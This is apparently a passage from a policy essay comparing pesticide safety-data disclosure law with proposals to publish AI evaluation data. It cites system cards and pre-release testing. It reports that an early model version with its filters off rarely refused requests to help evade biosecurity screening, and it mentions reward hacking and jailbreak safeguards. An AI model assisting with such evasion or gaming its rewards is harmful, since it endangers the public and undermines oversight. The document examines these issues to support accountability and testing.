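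After EPA registers the fungicide, she tries again. She files a Freedom of Information Act request with the archive number and signs a form stating that she is not seeking the study for a multinational pesticide producer. EPA's *Guide for FOIA Requests for Pesticide Information* promises a first written answer within 20 working days. In most cases, that answer includes at least some of the records. The agency can send her the main report without notifying the company. She can then recount the tumors, check the statistics and decide whether she agrees with the pathologist.

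She also wants to know what the stabilizer is, which takes longer. Under the process described in EPA's *Limitations on Disclosing Pesticide Information*, the agency first denies her request and contacts the company, which has 15 working days to justify its claim. If the company drops the claim, EPA releases the name. If it offers a justification, the agency's lawyers make the final decision.

If they side with the toxicologist, EPA notifies the company and releases the stabilizer's name on the 31st day after the company receives the notice, unless the company has asked a court for a preliminary injunction. The Chevron court held that Congress had given the decision to EPA, and that a court should review only whether the agency had stayed within its authority and considered the relevant factors, rather than decide the matter afresh.

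### Years of delay after 1978

Section 10(d) had little effect at first because the manufacturers went back to court. In July 1979, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York temporarily barred EPA from disclosing trade secret research data (*Amchem Products, Inc. v. Costle*, 1979). An order printed by the Environmental Law Reporter (1981) prohibited the agency from releasing the safety studies of another manufacturer, Pennwalt, on a list of products, but let it keep using Pennwalt's data to support other companies' applications.

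By 1982, several courts had rejected the manufacturers' constitutional arguments, but injunctions and agreements with EPA had kept their data secret for years. Safir and Davis wrote that summer that the disclosure provisions had "scarcely been implemented." Unions and environmental groups had sued in April for EPA's files on cancer, birth defects and other harms from a group of widely used or controversial pesticides. They alleged that the agency had an unofficial moratorium on disclosure. The EPA official they blamed denied ordering any slowdown. One of the pesticides was captan, which had also been among the products in the Chevron case. EPA had first tried to release studies on captan six years earlier.

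The manufacturers also asked Congress to narrow the rule. One proposal would have let the public read company summaries, instead of the raw data, in a supervised reading room. EPA's deputy administrator warned that this could destroy public confidence in the agency's decisions, and the proposal failed.

Another proposal would have protected "innovative methods and technology," meaning new techniques for studying a pesticide's chemistry, residues or metabolism. For five years, only government scientists, independent experts in the field, and the scientists and staff of nonprofit health, environmental or labor groups could have seen them. Supporters argued that companies needed the head start to justify developing pesticides for minor crops. Opponents replied that the category was vague enough to cause endless litigation and would cover environmental data that the public could already request.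 The House removed this protection from its bill, but the Senate's bill kept a version of it. The U.S. Code lists no amendment to section 10 between 1978 and 1984, so neither version became law. The opponents' objection was strong because the 1972 rule had just shown how much trouble an undefined category could cause.

The 1984 amendment may have made things slower. It removed a requirement that courts give priority to lawsuits over EPA's use of the override.

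### Weaknesses that remain

EPA set up its disclosure procedures in December 1978 as an interim measure. It proposed making them permanent in 1994, but EPA's *Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status* still describes the form that requesters must sign as part of its "interim procedures." A more serious problem is that the system depends on requests. EPA must make studies available but doesn't have to post them online, so a scientist who wants to compare 30 studies has to identify and request them. The 20-day promise also covers only the first answer. A dispute over a confidential attachment can take much longer, and a lawsuit can take longer than that.

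EPA's own analysis is easier to get. In 1985, the agency determined that certain staff reviews of company studies were not confidential, according to EPA's *Disclosure of Reviews of Pesticide Test Data*. Many of the released reviews are in an online database, according to EPA's *Pesticide Information Resources*. A reader can learn from a review that the agency found a tumor result unconvincing, but would usually need the study to check whether the agency was right.

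Companies can still claim too much information as confidential, though the rules leave them less room than in the 1970s. They can no longer claim a whole toxicity study on a registered pesticide, but they can put a passage in the confidential attachment even if it may not qualify. For most pesticides, they don't have to justify the claim when they submit the study. If the pesticide is one that a plant produces itself, usually through genetic engineering, the company must explain each claim on submission, and EPA suspends any review until it does.

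For everything else, a claim may go unexamined until somebody requests the attachment. EPA's guide discourages such requests by advising people to exclude anything that may be confidential so that they get a faster answer. That is sensible for someone who needs a study quickly, but if most people follow the advice, few claims will ever be challenged, and a company that exaggerates its claims will have little to fear. Requiring companies to justify their claims at the start for every pesticide would fix much of this, but it would also mean more paperwork for them and EPA.

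The secrecy of inert ingredients is a problem even when every confidentiality claim is honest, because these ingredients can make the sprayed mixture more toxic, as Benbrook and colleagues warned. EPA reviews safety information on each inert ingredient before approving it, but an outsider can't easily repeat that review without knowing what the ingredient is. If a study shows that the finished product harms fish more than the active ingredient does alone, the public is entitled to the result, but the name of the ingredient responsible may still be in the confidential attachment.

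## What outsiders have found in disclosed pesticide studies

Public access to safety studies can make pesticides safer if someone reads the studies, notices a problem that regulators missed and gets a decision changed. Outside scientists have done this in only a few documented cases. Public access played no part in exposing the worst scandal in the history of pesticide testing.

### The Industrial Bio-Test scandal

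At its height, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) of Northbrook, Illinois, ran more than a third of all toxicology tests in the United States. Its reported clients included Chevron and Mobay, the manufacturers that sued EPA in the 1970s to keep their studies confidential.

In 1976, Adrian Gross, an investigator at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), read an IBT study of the painkiller naproxen and thought it looked unrealistic. He inspected the laboratory and got its raw records, where he kept seeing the abbreviation "TBD/TDA," which meant that an animal's body had decomposed too badly to examine. In some studies, staff had replaced sick animals with healthy ones. A former employee later testified that a colleague had told him to falsify data and that this was common practice.

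The FDA audited 867 studies by Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) and rejected 618. IBT had also run more than 2,000 tests that supported 212 pesticides. In 1983, after a seven-year review, EPA reported that only 16% of IBT's results were valid. A jury convicted three former IBT officials that October. By then, manufacturers had replaced only a few of the invalid studies, and farmers were still spraying most of the pesticides.

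Public access played no part in the discovery of the IBT fraud. Congress did not open safety studies to the public until 1978, and even afterward, American and Canadian officials kept secret which chemicals depended on suspect IBT tests. A Saskatchewan newspaper, the Regina Leader-Post, obtained a Canadian list of 106 of them in 1980. Earlier access might have helped, since Gross became suspicious just by reading a report, and an independent toxicologist could have done the same. But confirming the fraud required the authority to enter the laboratory and read its records.

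Governments responded with Good Laboratory Practice, a set of record-keeping rules backed by inspections. But in 1991 EPA announced it was investigating Craven Laboratories in Texas for allegedly falsifying pesticide data.

Outside readers have had more success with studies that laboratories really did carry out but analyzed in a misleading way.

### Rereading the chlorpyrifos study

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that farmers once used widely. In 1998, a contract laboratory finished a study for the producer on whether chlorpyrifos harms the developing brain. The laboratory gave pregnant rats 0.3, 1 or 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day until their pups were 11 days old. It then measured the pups' brains and tested their behavior, and reported no effect on either at the two lower doses. At the highest dose, the pups had smaller brains, which the laboratory attributed to undernourishment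 because their mothers were ill.

Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018) noticed in a published summary that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, seemed smaller in some exposed pups. They used freedom of information law to get the full report, and reanalyzed the raw data in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*. If poor nutrition were the cause, the whole brain should shrink in proportion, so they divided the height of each pup's cerebellum by its brain weight. The laboratory had made this calculation for only a limited number of measurements. At the low and middle doses, where the mothers were healthy, the cerebellum was 8% to 11% smaller than in unexposed pups.

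The laboratory measured nine brain dimensions in only six animals of each sex at each dose, so one dimension could have stood out by chance. But the effect was statistically strong and appeared in both sexes at both doses. The laboratory had also failed to detect the behavioral effects of lead, which is known to damage developing brains. Its finding that chlorpyrifos had no effect on behavior at the lower doses is therefore not very reassuring.

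The researchers also found that half of the 80 cerebellum measurements were missing from a 2015 study of a related insecticide, chlorpyrifos-methyl. The laboratory had explained only 40% of the gaps.

EPA had reviewed the chlorpyrifos study long before. Its staff called one of the laboratory's calculations an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data," but Mie and colleagues found no sign that the agency had asked for a correction. The Supreme Court had this sort of failure in mind when it remarked that disclosure can provide a check on the regulator. The published summary made the researchers suspicious, but they needed the measurements for individual animals to test their suspicion. They could not have tested it with a summary of the kind California requires from AI developers.

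Scientists from Dow, its agricultural spinoff Corteva and the testing company Charles River defended the design, conduct and interpretation of both studies against the criticism in *Letter to the editor regarding "Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides"* (Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues, 2019).

European regulators came closer to the critics' view. In April 2019, five months after the reanalysis appeared, experts advising the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) agreed to treat the lowest dose in the rat study, 0.3 milligrams, as harmful, according to *Improving the Risk Assessment of Pesticides through the Integration of Human Biomonitoring*. Chlorpyrifos has since lost its EU approval. The reanalysis probably contributed, but the experts had other concerns. They could not rule out that the chemical damages DNA. Most of them also gave weight to studies linking prenatal exposure to learning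 and behavioral problems in children, according to EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment*.

By 2016, EPA had used the human studies to recommend an exposure limit at least 500 times stricter than the EU's, which rested on an industry rat study. Mie and colleagues worried about a rule EPA proposed in 2018 that would have required research data to be fully public before the agency could use it. The rule was presented as a way to increase openness, but it could have excluded the best evidence against chlorpyrifos, because epidemiologists often cannot publish their data without compromising the privacy of the people they studied.

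### Studies missing from EU files

Two of the same researchers, Mie and Rudén, came across a study that regulators had never received, on a form of the weedkiller glyphosate. They described it in *What you don't know can still hurt you* (2022). *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (2023) reports their search for others.

Researchers used EPA's published reviews, among other sources, to list brain development studies that companies had given the agency, then checked whether the companies had included the same studies in their European applications. Of the 35 studies they could check, nine (26%) were missing from the most recent European application, and the researchers could find no explanation.

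| Pesticide | How EU regulators learned of the study | Effect on EU decisions by mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Austria, which was leading the review, requested it | Stricter exposure limits; some uses restricted or ended |
| Ethoprophos | EFSA noticed that it was missing; the researchers supplied EPA's findings | Contributed to the loss of approval in 2019 |
| Pymetrozine | Germany learned of it, though the source is unclear | Contributed to a reproductive hazard classification |
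| Fluazinam | Regulators had it by 2021 | Possible; review continuing |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | The researchers told EFSA | Possible; review of glyphosate continuing |
| Pyridaben | The researchers told EFSA | Possible; review continuing |
| Fenamidone | The researchers told EFSA, though Bayer says it had disclosed the study's existence | Possible, but the approval had already ended |
| Fenamiphos | The researchers told EFSA | None |
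| Buprofezin | The researchers told EFSA | Unknown |

Three of the missing studies had therefore affected decisions, but the researchers clearly contributed in only one case, that of ethoprophos. Reviewers working for EPA had concluded in 2005 that ethoprophos made young male rats more active at every dose tested. The EU's reviewers, assessing the same study that year, had reported no behavioral effects. In 2017, the researchers told EFSA about the EPA reviewers' conclusion, and EFSA eventually adopted it.

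None of the five studies that the researchers themselves brought to EFSA's attention had changed a decision by the time the researchers published their findings. Such studies still belong in an application, because a result that looks unimportant alone can matter when combined with others.

The companies denied breaking any rules. Syngenta, which sponsored three of the studies, said it had complied with all EU and Swiss data requests and had produced the studies to meet American guidelines (Lawler 2023, *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU*). Two Japanese companies also replied. Nissan Chemical said it had submitted its 2007 pyridaben study in February 2023, and ISK said it had submitted its 2005 fluazinam study in 2020 and had no duty to do so sooner (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Pesticide firms withheld brain toxicity studies from EU regulators, study finds*).

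Bayer, which also sponsored three studies, gave the fullest defense in its *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies*. It argued that the ethoprophos and fenamiphos studies were unfinished when it first applied for EU approval, that the rules then required it to report only new evidence of harm, and that none of its three studies would have changed the assessments. It had also sold both products, along with the studies, before the new owner applied to renew their approvals in 2016.

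The timing is a reasonable defense of Bayer's original applications, but it doesn't explain why the studies were missing from the renewals years later. Mie and Rudén read EU law as requiring an applicant to include every existing study or justify leaving it out. They acknowledged that they could not tell whether the sponsor or the later applicant was at fault, and that they had not done a detailed legal analysis. Bayer's claim that the studies would have made no difference is weaker, because EFSA eventually adopted EPA's reading of the ethoprophos study and the result counted against the chemical.

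The 26% figure covers one type of test that EU rules do not always require, so it may not hold for other types. It also leaves out any study that a company withheld from both EU and US regulators.

### How Europeans gained access

EU law normally lets an agency withhold a document if releasing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless the public interest in disclosure is stronger. De Bandt's *EFSA's decisions refusing access to the toxicity and carcinogenicity studies* explains that the law presumes the public interest is stronger when information "relates to emissions into the environment," so a company cannot use its commercial interests to block release. In two rulings in November 2016, the EU's highest court held that "emissions" include pesticides released in normal use as well as pollution from factories.

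That left open whether a study of tumors in laboratory mice counts as information about emissions. Four members of the European Parliament raised the question in a case about glyphosate, the world's most widely used pesticide. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had called it probably carcinogenic to humans in March 2015. Eight months later, EFSA called it unlikely to cause cancer, partly on the basis of unpublished studies that the cancer agency had not assessed.

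In March 2016, the politicians asked EFSA for everything it had used. According to the EU General Court's judgment in *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), this came to about 1,500 studies, so the politicians narrowed their request to the studies on cancer, 75 of which were unpublished. EFSA released the raw data and findings that December but withheld the descriptions of the methods and the discussions of the results. It argued that the companies had invested heavily in the studies and that outsiders could check its conclusions without the missing parts. The politicians sued over the 12 studies they considered most important. Monsanto and another manufacturer, Cheminova, joined the case on EFSA's side but did not file written statements.

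The court ruled against EFSA in March 2019, three years after the request. It held that the studies did relate to emissions (FoodNavigator, *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies*, 2019). In its press release, the court said the public has an interest in knowing how a pesticide could affect the environment as well as how much of it people release (reproduced in European Ombudsman, *Judgments of the General Court*, 2019). The same day, the court ruled for Anthony Tweedale, a toxicologist. He had asked in 2014 for two studies key to setting the acceptable daily intake of glyphosate (Burchi, *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information*, 2019).

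An American requester would have had an easier argument because section 10(d) covers methods as well as results, but she would still have had to ask for each study.

Later in 2019, the EU adopted a regulation that goes further than American law by requiring EFSA to publish the studies behind new applications without waiting for a request. Companies must also notify EFSA of each new study before or when it begins, so that regulators can tell if one is missing. By 2024, EFSA was preparing to apply the notification duty to safeners and synergists, which are added to pesticides to protect the crop or strengthen the active ingredient (EFSA's *32nd PSN Network Minutes* (2024)).

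The duty to notify applies only to studies commissioned since March 2021. Regulators will depend on older studies for many years, because companies rarely repeat them when renewing an approval and few new ingredients are approved. Of the 318 pesticide ingredients that Mie and Rudén counted as approved in the EU, only four had first been approved in the previous five years.

### Reanalyzing the glyphosate tumors

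The 2019 ruling gave outsiders access to fuller reports. *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate* (Portier, 2020) used them, along with regulatory documents and tumor counts published in an industry-backed review. That review, *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate* (Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues, 2015), had a Monsanto employee among its authors and found little cause for concern.

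Portier identified 21 long-term studies in rats and mice and judged 13 good enough to reanalyze. He mainly used a trend test, which asks whether tumors become more common as the dose rises across all the groups. The laboratories had mostly compared each dosed group separately with the undosed animals, a method that can miss a gradual increase. He also pooled studies of the same sex and strain, using this model:

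log-odds of a tumor in study *i* = αᵢ + β × dose

Here αᵢ lets each study have its own background tumor rate, and β is the effect of dose shared by all the studies. If β is reliably above zero, the studies together are evidence of an increase, even if most of them are inconclusive alone. For kidney tumors in male mice of one strain, only one of five studies showed a significant trend on the standard test. After pooling all five studies, the chance of seeing a trend this strong without a real effect was below one in 1,000.

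Portier found significant increases for 37 combinations of tumor and animal group and concluded that glyphosate can cause cancer in laboratory animals. He wrote that EPA had discussed only 12 of the 37. He also noticed that EPA's 2017 assessment counted a mouse study from IBT among those showing no tumors of concern. EPA had concluded in 1983 that the study was probably falsified.

Before Portier's paper, EPA and EFSA had explained why they discounted the tumors they knew of. They said that most of the increases were not significant when individual dose groups were compared with controls, that the increases did not recur consistently in similar studies, and that they often came without the tissue changes that usually precede a tumor. EFSA added that the increases appeared only at very high doses. Portier replied that under both agencies' own guidelines, a significant trend is enough to rule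 out chance, and that the pooled results were more consistent than the agencies had recognized.

His results support a more cautious conclusion than the one he drew. He ran 496 tests, and 41 were significant at the 5% level. If glyphosate had no effect, chance would still produce up to about 25. An excess that large is unlikely to be luck, as he calculated, but many of the individual findings could be false alarms. The tests also overlap, because he often counted benign and malignant tumors both separately and together. Tumors in mice that ate thousands of milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day are also weak evidence about the risk to someone eating bread with traces of it.

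The reanalysis did not settle the dispute. Mie and Rudén still listed glyphosate as approved in the EU in January 2023, almost three years later.

### What happened to the rest of the studies

Outsiders plausibly influenced two decisions, on chlorpyrifos and ethoprophos, though regulators had other reasons to act in both cases. These two cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because researchers are more likely to publish when they find something. Companies may also run better studies when they know outsiders could read them, and these cases wouldn't show that benefit.

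Politicians and campaign groups could fight for access to the studies, but they needed specialists to make use of them. Few people would know that cerebellum height should be compared with brain weight, or notice that a laboratory had chosen the wrong statistical test. Much of the best evidence for disclosure comes from two people, Mie and Rudén, who worked on both the chlorpyrifos reanalysis and the search for missing studies.

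Most of the material has attracted far less attention. The chlorpyrifos study was about 20 years old when outsiders reanalyzed it. The pesticide's producer submitted 100 unpublished toxicology and metabolism studies for one European review. Mie and colleagues estimated that these studies ran to tens of thousands of pages, and suspected that regulators didn't have the staff to check everything either.

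A regulator's assessment is shorter than the studies it reviews and can be more useful to people who are not toxicologists. In December 2025, the EU's highest court annulled the European Commission's refusal to reconsider its renewal of the insecticide cypermethrin, according to *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026) by PAN Europe, the campaign group that brought the case. The group could point to concerns in the European Food Safety Authority's published conclusions and did not have to reanalyze any animal data.

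Outsiders can't reanalyze studies that companies withhold, so Mie and Rudén proposed that government inspectors, who already visit testing laboratories, collect lists of every study the laboratories have run and compare them with what companies submit. They also wanted penalties for withholding studies. They knew of no pesticide company that had faced prosecution in Europe for doing so, whereas the drug company GlaxoSmithKline accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million in 2012 for failing to give American regulators safety data on a diabetes drug.

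## Deciding which AI evaluation data would be disclosed

An AI law modeled on section 10(d) of FIFRA would treat evaluations as safety data, which the public could see, and training as a manufacturing process, which the developer could keep secret. This division works for much of what a developer holds, but less well for the tests themselves, which can lose their value once published, and for results that would help someone build a weapon.

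### Sorting the GPT-6.2 report

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, with a system card, a report on a new model's testing and safeguards. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training, dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the company's internal use of the models. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

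The table sorts the information behind such a report, including material that developers don't normally publish. "Effect" covers both testers' methods and their results, because section 10(d) treats the two alike.

| Information | Closest pesticide equivalent | Effect, process or neither? |
|---|---|---|
| Headline results and risk ratings | A study's results and their significance | Effect |
| Results before safeguards | Toxicity of the active ingredient alone | Effect |
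| Sample sizes and confidence | Number of animals and the statistics | Effect |
| Prompts and tools used to draw out ability | Test method | Effect, with some overlap with process |
| Test questions | Test method | Neither |
| Transcripts | Measurements of individual animals | Effect |
| Safeguard details | Inert ingredients | Effect for how well they work, process for how they work |
| Training methods | How the factory makes the chemical | Process |
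| Weights | The product itself | Neither |

The ratings are easy to classify, but readers need the standard behind a rating to interpret it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, also from November, describes a trial in which teams worked on research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Section 10(d) makes the "significance" of a test available for disclosure as well as its results, so an AI equivalent could require the developer to answer that question.

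Sample sizes should be public too, and they have little commercial value. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results collected from seven academics. If each prediction were scored as right or wrong and a model got 15 right, its accuracy would be 71%. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 86%, so the model might be doing no better than a coin toss.

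Transcripts resemble the measurements of individual rat pups that let outsiders reanalyze the chlorpyrifos study. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a benchmark score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Transcripts show what happened in those cases, which readers can't learn from an average score.

Training methods are the clearest example of a manufacturing process, and developers guard them closely. Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Mythos 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic described its data preparation for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in general terms, such as "deduplication and classification."

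Sometimes, though, the process itself is hazardous. Morten (2023), in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, describes how FDA inspectors found deadly contamination in an antibiotic from the Winthrop Chemical Company in 1941. Winthrop had put tablet machines for two products next to each other, so workers could easily mix up the drugs. The company tried to keep its process secret, but the FDA published the details, and the case led to manufacturing standards for the whole industry.

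The AI equivalent might be a training method that accidentally rewards a model for cheating on its tasks, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card has a section on this problem. A law that protected training methods from disclosure would therefore need a public safety override like EPA's.

How often a safeguard such as a filter fails is an effect, while its exact rules are part of the design. According to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's card has sections on real-time safeguards and on resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including the limitations of that monitoring. Developers can evidently describe safeguards at some length. FIFRA is a poor guide here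 because it lets companies hide inert ingredients that can change how toxic a product is.

A model's weights are neither an effect nor a process. Unlike a pesticide, which a rival can buy and analyze, a closed model gives its customers only answers. Publishing the weights would give away the whole product and let anyone remove its safeguards. Hattingh accepts that outsiders may sometimes need access to the weights to understand a risk, but suggests that a disclosure law could exempt weights by name.

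### Results with and without safeguards

The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested Astra in several configurations before its release. In one, OpenAI had switched off the filters for dangerous biological content but left the refusal training in place. An early version in this configuration rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

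On this test, the early version of OpenAI's model depended almost entirely on its filters. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the filters off. A report on the finished product alone would have shown these refusals but not the early version's dependence on filters.

Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give approved government bodies their test results from before and after safeguards are applied. They suggest that companies at least tell the public whether a model crossed a stated threshold. That minimum is too low, since it might not have revealed Astra's weakness. Section 10(d) covers tests of a pesticide's separate ingredients, and an AI version could similarly make public the tests of a model with some safeguards removed.

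The law would have to define its terms carefully. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some tests as "without guardrails" even though the models still refused requests, and that Anthropic had not said how often its "low-refusal" versions refused. They argue that a version without safeguards should comply with every request it can fulfill. But Astra had more than two configurations, and SecureBio also tested one with neither the filters nor the trained biological safeguards. Developers should therefore report results for each configuration they test and say which safeguards were on.

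### Where the comparison with chemicals strains

Publishing the plan for a pesticide study doesn't change how the rats respond, but an AI model can learn a test's questions if they end up in its training data. A high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. Bio-Probe is especially vulnerable because it relies on unpublished results. Releasing its questions would also make seven academics' findings public before they chose to publish them.

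Developers could release a test's questions when they retire it. They already revise their tests. The change log for the GPT-6 Astra card shows that OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September 2026 and added the model's scores on the new versions. A law could require developers to release the old questions after such an update, unless the old questions were so similar to the new ones that releasing them would spoil the new test. Until then, the developer could publish a few examples and let a government agency hold the rest.

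A test can also be used as training material. In EUREKA-Bench, another evaluation in the GPT-6.2 card, a model develops new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology and is scored on how accurately those methods predict results withheld from it. A developer could use the same tasks and scoring to train a model to be better at biology. Publishing the full suite would therefore disclose something close to a manufacturing tool, and might also spread a dangerous ability.

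Prompts and tools raise a similar problem. Bowen and colleagues note that better prompts or new software around a model can improve its performance. Safety testers need these improvements to avoid underestimating a danger, and a product team would want them for its customers. The public mainly needs to know how hard the testers tried, including which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and how much computing power it used. The exact wording of the prompts matters mostly to someone who wants to repeat the test.

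Copying FIFRA's wording into an AI law would create a loophole, because FIFRA's protection for manufacturing processes extends to quality control. In a factory, quality control means checking that each batch matches the specification. AI developers test models throughout training and use the results to decide what to do next, so they could describe almost any evaluation as quality control. An AI law would have to keep safety test data open to the public even if the developer also uses the tests to improve the model.

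Chemicals also stay the same for longer than AI models. A pesticide company generally needs EPA's approval to change its formula, so a 20-year-old study can still describe what farmers spray. SecureBio got access to Astra on October 26, 2026, and received updated versions on November 6, before the public release on November 17. METR (2026) completed its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, more than six weeks before Anthropic released the model.

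*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Each published result should therefore identify the version tested, and the developer should have to announce any later change that makes the result unreliable.

The lack of standard tests is a bigger problem. Pesticide companies follow official test guidelines, while AI developers mostly choose their own tests. Turner found evaluations in the GPT-6.2 card that he had never seen before. New tests are useful as models improve, but they make it hard to compare one report with another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, acknowledged that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science.

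A duty to disclose could discourage testing, because a developer that runs fewer tests has fewer bad results to publish. FIFRA limits this problem by denying registration to a company that skips a required study. An AI law that didn't require a license would need its own list of minimum tests, and someone would have to keep it current. In September 2026, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* for Claude Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for its more serious biological threshold since May.

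### Withholding dangerous information

Section 10(d) has no exclusion for findings that would be dangerous to publish, and it hardly needs one, because learning that a fungicide causes tumors in rats doesn't help anyone make a weapon. An AI disclosure law may need such an exclusion, since a transcript of a model passing a weapons test might help someone build a weapon.

The state AI laws already let developers withhold information to protect public safety. If a new law stopped them from withholding safety data as a trade secret, they would have a strong incentive to claim that the same passages are dangerous to publish. The security exemption therefore needs a separate test that disregards lost profits. The developer should have to show that publication would give someone substantial help in causing serious harm, beyond what that person could easily get elsewhere.

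The developer should also have to publish as much as it safely can. If a model helped with a dangerous laboratory procedure, the public version could omit the steps but still give the success rate, the number of attempts and the general type of task. OpenAI has already announced that both GPT-6.2 models reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, so it evidently tolerates the risk that attackers will learn which models to target. That weakens the case a developer might make for withholding even a success rate because of the same risk.

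Computer security has a useful rule for disclosing weaknesses in safeguards. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But they argue against relying on secrecy, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone describes it, and outside scrutiny helps get flaws fixed.

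SecureBio did much the same with Astra. It reported the missing refusals, OpenAI changed the model, and SecureBio described the problem publicly in December. Developers should normally be able to keep a safeguard's weakness secret only until they fix it, with a deadline so that they can't postpone the repair forever.

Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous may have to stay secret indefinitely, because no software update can make people immune. Navaie's proposed code for safety researchers includes a procedure for judging such information. Under a disclosure law, a government reviewer with the right scientific expertise should make that judgment and favor secrecy in close cases, because a mistaken release can't be undone. Wrongly redacted passages could still be released later, and the government would have the full text in the meantime.

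### Who checks the secrecy claims

Hattingh's proposed clause would stop developers from redacting trade secrets whose disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, whereas FIFRA sorts information by subject. In the GPT-6.2 case, the clause would probably require disclosure of the results obtained without safeguards but not the Bio-Probe questions. It could also cover a training method that made a model dangerous, which a strict division between effects and processes would exclude.

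The clause's flexibility is also a weakness, because experts could reasonably disagree about whether the public needs to see a tester's prompts, and the developer would make the first decision. When EPA had to judge trade secret claims case by case, from 1972 to 1978, disclosure nearly stopped. The clause also applies only to redactions, not to what a developer leaves out from the start.

Hattingh suggests that lawmakers could add specific categories that must be public, such as descriptions of testing techniques that readers need to judge whether the tests were adequate. That would make his clause more useful and much more like section 10(d).

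He also describes a proposed federal law on AI liability that would give developers legal protection if they published certain information. They could redact trade secrets only if these were "unrelated to the safety" of the product. That standard goes too far for a general disclosure rule because almost everything about a frontier model, including its weights, has some connection to safety.

Hattingh would have developers send their redactions and justifications to the state attorney general, who would check the claims. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or offer another way to disclose the information, and the public would then get an updated document. He leaves open whether the review should be mandatory and whether an independent agency should do it instead. An agency with technical staff seems the better choice, since a lawyer would struggle to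 tell whether a testing method was new.

The Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers most industrial chemicals, has a more developed system for handling secrecy claims. Since Congress amended it in 2016, companies have generally had to justify these claims when they make them. EPA must review most claims that hide a chemical's identity, and at least a quarter of the others, within 90 days. Protection usually expires after 10 years unless the company justifies it again. Like FIFRA, the Act gives health and safety studies much less protection than it gives manufacturing processes.

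An agency could deter abuse by reviewing only a sample of redactions, which would take less work than reviewing them all. If it reviewed a random quarter, a developer that made ten doubtful redactions would have about a 94% chance of having at least one reviewed. But the agency would also need the power to impose a penalty. Otherwise, the developer would risk only having to restore the passage.

The Act's timetable is too slow for AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, and the company released the models' successors 69 days later, before a 90-day review of the card would have ended. An AI agency would need to decide on disclosure within weeks, and keeping data secret for one or two years would make more sense than for ten.

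Readers could also help check secrecy claims. Hattingh notes that federal law on hazardous chemicals lets members of the public petition for a challenge to such a claim. A biologist, for example, might notice a suspicious gap that the agency's sample had missed.

### Access for vetted researchers

Some evaluation data may be too sensitive to put online but still useful to independent scientists. Morten proposes that federal agencies create "gardens" of company secrets with controlled access. Each agency would decide who could use the information and for what purpose, with legal and technical restrictions to keep competitors from exploiting it.

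Morten cites Flyers Rights, a group that sought technical details of Boeing's 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. The group argued that outside experts needed to see what Boeing had submitted to evaluate the government's decision to let the plane fly again. It lost in the district court and was appealing when Morten wrote. Controlled access could have let independent engineers read the documents without giving them to Boeing's rivals.

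For AI, such an arrangement would suit transcripts with dangerous passages, test questions still in use and exact prompts. Vetting people is possible, because developers already do it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations working in biomedicine and cybersecurity to apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards than the public version of the same model. But Anthropic chooses whom to admit, and it gives them access to the model, not to its test records.

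Outside evaluators also depend on AI developers. For its observations on Mythos 5.2, METR relied on access through the same kind of interface that software developers use, plus some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Under Morten's approach, a public agency would control access instead. Researchers would also need the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's permission.

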